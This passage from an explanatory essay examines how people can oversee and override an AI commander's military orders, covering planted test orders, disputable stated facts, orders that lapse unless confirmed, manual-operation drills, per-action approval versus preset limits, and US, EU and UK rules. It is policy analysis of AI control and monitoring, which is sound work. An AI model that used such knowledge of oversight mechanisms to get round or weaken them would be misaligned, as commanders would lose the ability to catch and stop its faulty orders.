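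Headquarters could also plant faulty orders, which would give people practice and reveal errors that several reviewers share. Practice matters because people often miss things they rarely see. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Airports already use a similar method, in which software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, then displays a message that the weapon was fictional.

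Planted orders would also make operators' doubts correct more often. With one faulty order in 1,000, only 1.6% of an operator's doubts concern a faulty order. If headquarters plants nine more faulty orders in every 1,000, that share rises to about 14%, which gives operators more reason to keep checking their doubts. But someone has to stop every planted order before it does harm. Soldiers might also mistake a strange but sound order for another drill, so it would be safer to plant the orders among staff reviewers than to send them to a gun crew.

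### Objecting without stopping work

People may hesitate to object if their only option is to stop everything. Toyota's factories have long had a cord that any worker can pull when they notice a defect. Pulling it calls a team leader, and the line stops only if the problem is still unsolved when the car reaches a set point.

An AI commander's orders could work in a similar way if each listed the main facts it relied on. For example, an order might list the northern bridge as intact, based on a survey of 3 May. An engineer who had seen that the bridge was destroyed could dispute that fact, and headquarters would hold the orders that depended on it for up to an hour while other orders went ahead. The engineer could delay an order but not cancel it.

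An operator who can delay an order without doing much harm can act on a doubt when less is at stake. An operator with a 1.6% suspicion that an order is faulty should refuse outright only if obeying a faulty order would do at least 62 times as much harm as refusing a sound one. If a brief hold does a tenth as much harm as a refusal, the threshold for holding is about six times.

Settling disputes would take staff time. If people disputed 5% of 1,000 daily orders and each dispute took 20 minutes, headquarters would need about two extra shifts a day. The design also depends on the system listing the facts that actually determined its order, which is hard to guarantee for a modern AI. Toyota has decades of experience with its cord, but nobody appears to have tried an equivalent for orders from an AI.

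A reporting channel outside the chain of command can make people more willing to challenge the AI, and it would let someone count complaints that look isolated to each manager. American aviation has had one since 1976. Pilots and controllers report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them, and the aviation regulator waives some penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation. An army could send reports about its planning system to an inspector who does not answer to the commander using it. It would have to pay for investigators, protect secrets and accept some unfounded complaints. The aviation scheme has collected a great many reports, but its effect on safety is hard to separate from that of everything else that has made flying safer. Such a channel would usually be too slow to change the orders for a convoy that leaves in an hour.

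### Orders that expire and work by hand

Train drivers in many countries have to keep pressing a handle or pedal, and the train brakes if they stop. An AI's orders could similarly lapse unless a person confirmed them shortly before they took effect. Perimeter worked the opposite way, because silence from the leadership counted towards a launch.

Making orders lapse unless an officer confirms them works even when nobody can reach the convoy to cancel its order, but it also stops sound orders when communications fail. Suppose one order in 1,000 is faulty, the confirming officer catches 35% of faulty orders and never blocks a sound one, and 5% of confirmations get lost. Then out of every 1,000 orders, about 50 sound ones lapse, and the rule stops only 38% of faulty ones. The rule is worthwhile only if a faulty order does at least 130 times as much harm as losing a sound one. That could justify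 it for an order to shell a town, but probably not for a fuel delivery. An enemy who knew about the rule could also stop the army's orders by jamming its radios.

Regular practice at working manually keeps it practical to shut the system down. A headquarters might work without its planner on one day in 20. If staff managed a tenth of their usual work that day, the practice would reduce total output by 4.5%. In the earlier example, if regular practice had kept the loss from a shutdown at 20 instead of letting it rise to 60, any suspicion above 20% would have justified shutting the system down.

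Airlines train pilots in simulators for this purpose, though practice helps only with the failures it covers. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 Max airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after Boeing added software that could push the nose down. Kahn and colleagues note that pilots could override the software, but Boeing had not explained the change well, and crews did not respond as Boeing's safety analysis had assumed. An army that updates its AI every few months would have to update its drills too.

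### Approving each action or setting limits beforehand

These designs all rely on people being able to usefully correct individual orders. In an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, Michael Santoro, a management professor at Santa Clara University, disputes that people can do this in combat and calls real-time override "structurally fragile".

Santoro gives the example of a patrol that has heard of a threat from a white van and then sees one. The soldiers judge the van by its movements, its timing and how close it is to known dangers. He argues that if such cues are regular enough to guide soldiers, engineers can build them into a model, which will not be tired or frightened. If the situation is too strange for a model trained on a great deal of data, he sees little reason to expect a stressed person to do better. He also thinks leaders should decide in advance how much risk to civilians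 they will accept to avoid missing a threat, because soldiers under fire would each weigh those risks differently.

During the fighting, people would still watch for signs that the whole system was drifting or failing, and step in if they saw any, instead of questioning each shot. The random checks by scouts are a version of this.

Americans for Responsible Innovation draws the opposite conclusion from much the same evidence. It agrees that supervision under time pressure often turns into automatic approval, but it argues that a model can fail without warning when conditions differ from its training data, and that an enemy will try to cause such failures. Maven's image recognition, for instance, was trained on pictures of the Middle East and was of little use when the military first applied it to Ukraine. The developers added Ukrainian images only after somebody had noticed the problem. Because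 designers cannot foresee every condition, the group wants a person to authorise each use of lethal force, with enough time to think and only narrow exceptions.

Santoro would presumably reply that the person will not notice the failure either. That is a strong point about someone who, in his words, has "no more information than the system itself possesses", but it does not apply to an engineer who has seen the broken bridge. A person can also be useful without being better than the model at recognising a threat. If the patrol is unsure about the van and can safely wait, it can let the van pass and look again.

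The Patriot shootdowns give each side some support. The people meant to catch the errors confirmed them, as Santoro would expect. But the errors began in the design he would rely on. A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, found fault with Patriot's displays, software and operating philosophy as well as its crews.

Limits set beforehand might have protected the school in Minab better than another approval on the day of the strike. One such limit would forbid striking a fixed target until an analyst has checked its record against recent images. That rule would have applied even if a hurried officer had no doubts about the target, but it would also have delayed many sound strikes at the start of the war. A limit also has to be hard for commanders to waive.

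The choice between the two approaches therefore depends mainly on whether the person has separate information and whether the action can wait. In *The End of the Loop* (2026), DiNapoli, an Army lawyer, argues for dropping the language of loops. For example, a driver using cruise control is in the loop if the loop includes steering, but on the loop if it covers only speed. DiNapoli instead proposes a standard of "meaningful human control", which people would establish at several stages, from development to use. This avoids a false choice between design and approval, but an army would still have to decide how much control is meaningful at each stage.

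### What the American directive requires

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Any weapon with autonomous functions must be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force.

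Santoro points out that the directive does not ban autonomous weapons, require a person to approve each use of force, or specify where in the process people should exercise judgment. An officer could arguably comply by studying an area, setting limits on a weapon and switching it on for an hour, without seeing any of the targets it selected.

Among the directive's more concrete rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, is that a weapon that can't complete an engagement within its set limits must break it off or request operator input. This resembles an order that lapses. If machine learning changes how the weapon works, it must be retested. The Congressional Research Service (2026) adds that three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before development, and three before the military fields it, unless it is exempt.

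The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for "urgent military need". Congress has since required the Pentagon to report each waiver within 30 days, with the reason and expected duration, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. It is hard to know how much the review has prevented. Around the time of the 2023 revision, Breaking Defense relayed a statement implying that no weapon had yet gone through the review. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) found the Pentagon still largely unwilling to discuss particular weapons.

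For an AI at the top of a chain of command, the larger problem is that the directive governs only weapons. If a system chooses the targets but a person fires at them, the weapon is not autonomous under the definition, however little the person knows. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system itself. That would bring a system like Maven closer to the directive's tests and reviews, but they still wouldn't cover an AI that orders engineers across a collapsed bridge.

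### The strategy and memorandum of 2026

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that calls for adoption at "wartime speed". It tells the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, where AI doesn't quite do what people want. It aims to make new commercial models available within 30 days of their public release and sets up a board that can waive internal requirements not set by law. One of its projects would develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes.

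Faster updates could correct known faults sooner. But officers learn a system's weaknesses by working with it, and some of that knowledge goes out of date whenever the model changes. Thirty days is also little time to test a system for faults that appear only in unfamiliar conditions.

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, puts more emphasis on control, requiring military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It defines a chain of command as a succession of "individuals", which seems to leave no formal place for an AI. Commanders remain accountable for how their people use the technology.

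The memorandum orders the defence secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence to write standard testing methods. It does not name an office that must certify each system as reliable before use, or explain what happens when one fails. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, writes in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz) that a standard "is only as good as the means to verify it". A regional commander could be accountable for a planning system without being able to test it or knowing whether anyone else had tested it.

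The memorandum also requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on. Like having replaceable suppliers, this protects operations if a supplier refuses to cooperate, but neither measure guarantees that a commander can stop the system.

The memorandum may also have weakened an explicit safeguard. A 2024 White House framework had prohibited agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop from decisions critical to a president's use of nuclear weapons. The memorandum rescinded the Biden policy that the framework accompanied, along with "associated guidance". The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review contains the same commitment, and the 2024 US–China statement contains a looser version, so the prohibition may well continue on another basis.

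The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update Directive 3000.09. Senator Ruben Gallego, worried about haste, asked Hegseth how he would reduce the risks if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' judgment (Gallego 2026). No updated directive had appeared publicly by early December, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to the rules.

*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November with plans for a new command for drones and robots, which would have a human commander and be operating by October 2027. According to the memo, if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the defence secretary can delegate powers the department already has.

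### Proposals for a law

The Pentagon can change a directive whenever it chooses, so some members of Congress want to put the directive's main requirements into statute. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill with rules for autonomous weapons and military AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) lists requirements that would help meet some conditions for an override more than others.

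| Requirement in the Senate draft | Condition it mainly serves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring data for the people in control | Detection | Whether any of the data come from outside the system |
| Records of the data and logic behind each choice of target | Detection, mostly afterwards | Whether anyone reads them before a strike |
| Ways to intervene or end an action | Means | How much time people have to use them |
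| A fail-safe for manual control | Means | Whether people practise using it |
| A central record of failures and near misses | Detection in later cases | Whether people can report without fear |

The draft would also support the authority of commanders and operators by requiring that they can exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. None of the requirements in the table sets a minimum time for review or protects someone who refuses a suspect order.

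The draft would fill part of the gap in the memorandum by making the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for checking that systems work in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy. However, the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon had asked to cut that office's budget by two thirds. The draft would also ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not from choosing nuclear targets. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text negotiated with the House, and the final wording may differ from the June draft.

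Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the requirement if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that must act without delay would be exempt. Suppliers would also have to show that their systems are robust and explainable before winning a contract.

The group bases the figure partly on a laboratory study of how quickly drivers of automated cars grasp a traffic situation. It says people can achieve very little in under three seconds and gain little more after about seven. But the operator who shot down the Tornado had almost ten seconds, which the group itself calls too short to override the system meaningfully. Patriot would probably also qualify for the defensive exemption.

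A five-second delay would add little time to other operations. One person could wait that long for each of 1,000 targets in less than an hour and a half. The delay might be long enough for someone to stop an obvious mistake, such as a weapon locking on to an ambulance in plain view, but it would not have been long enough to discover that a building in Minab had become a school. The group accepts that operators need training and a clear view of why the machine made its recommendation, as well as time. The certification rule might therefore do more good than the delay, if the tests include conditions the supplier did not choose.

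### European and British rules

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets more specific requirements for the people who oversee systems it classes as high-risk. They must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. When a system identifies someone remotely from a face or other physical feature, two people must usually verify the match separately before anyone acts on it. Unlike the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, this check is meant to catch the machine's mistakes, but it still helps only if the two people don't rely on the same poor image.

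The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Since 2022, British defence policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This wording is about as flexible as the American wording.

The EU's AI Act covers AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim welfare benefits, and Robodebt was used to reclaim them. But the Act applies only to systems that count as AI, and a program that just divides an annual income by 26 probably would not.
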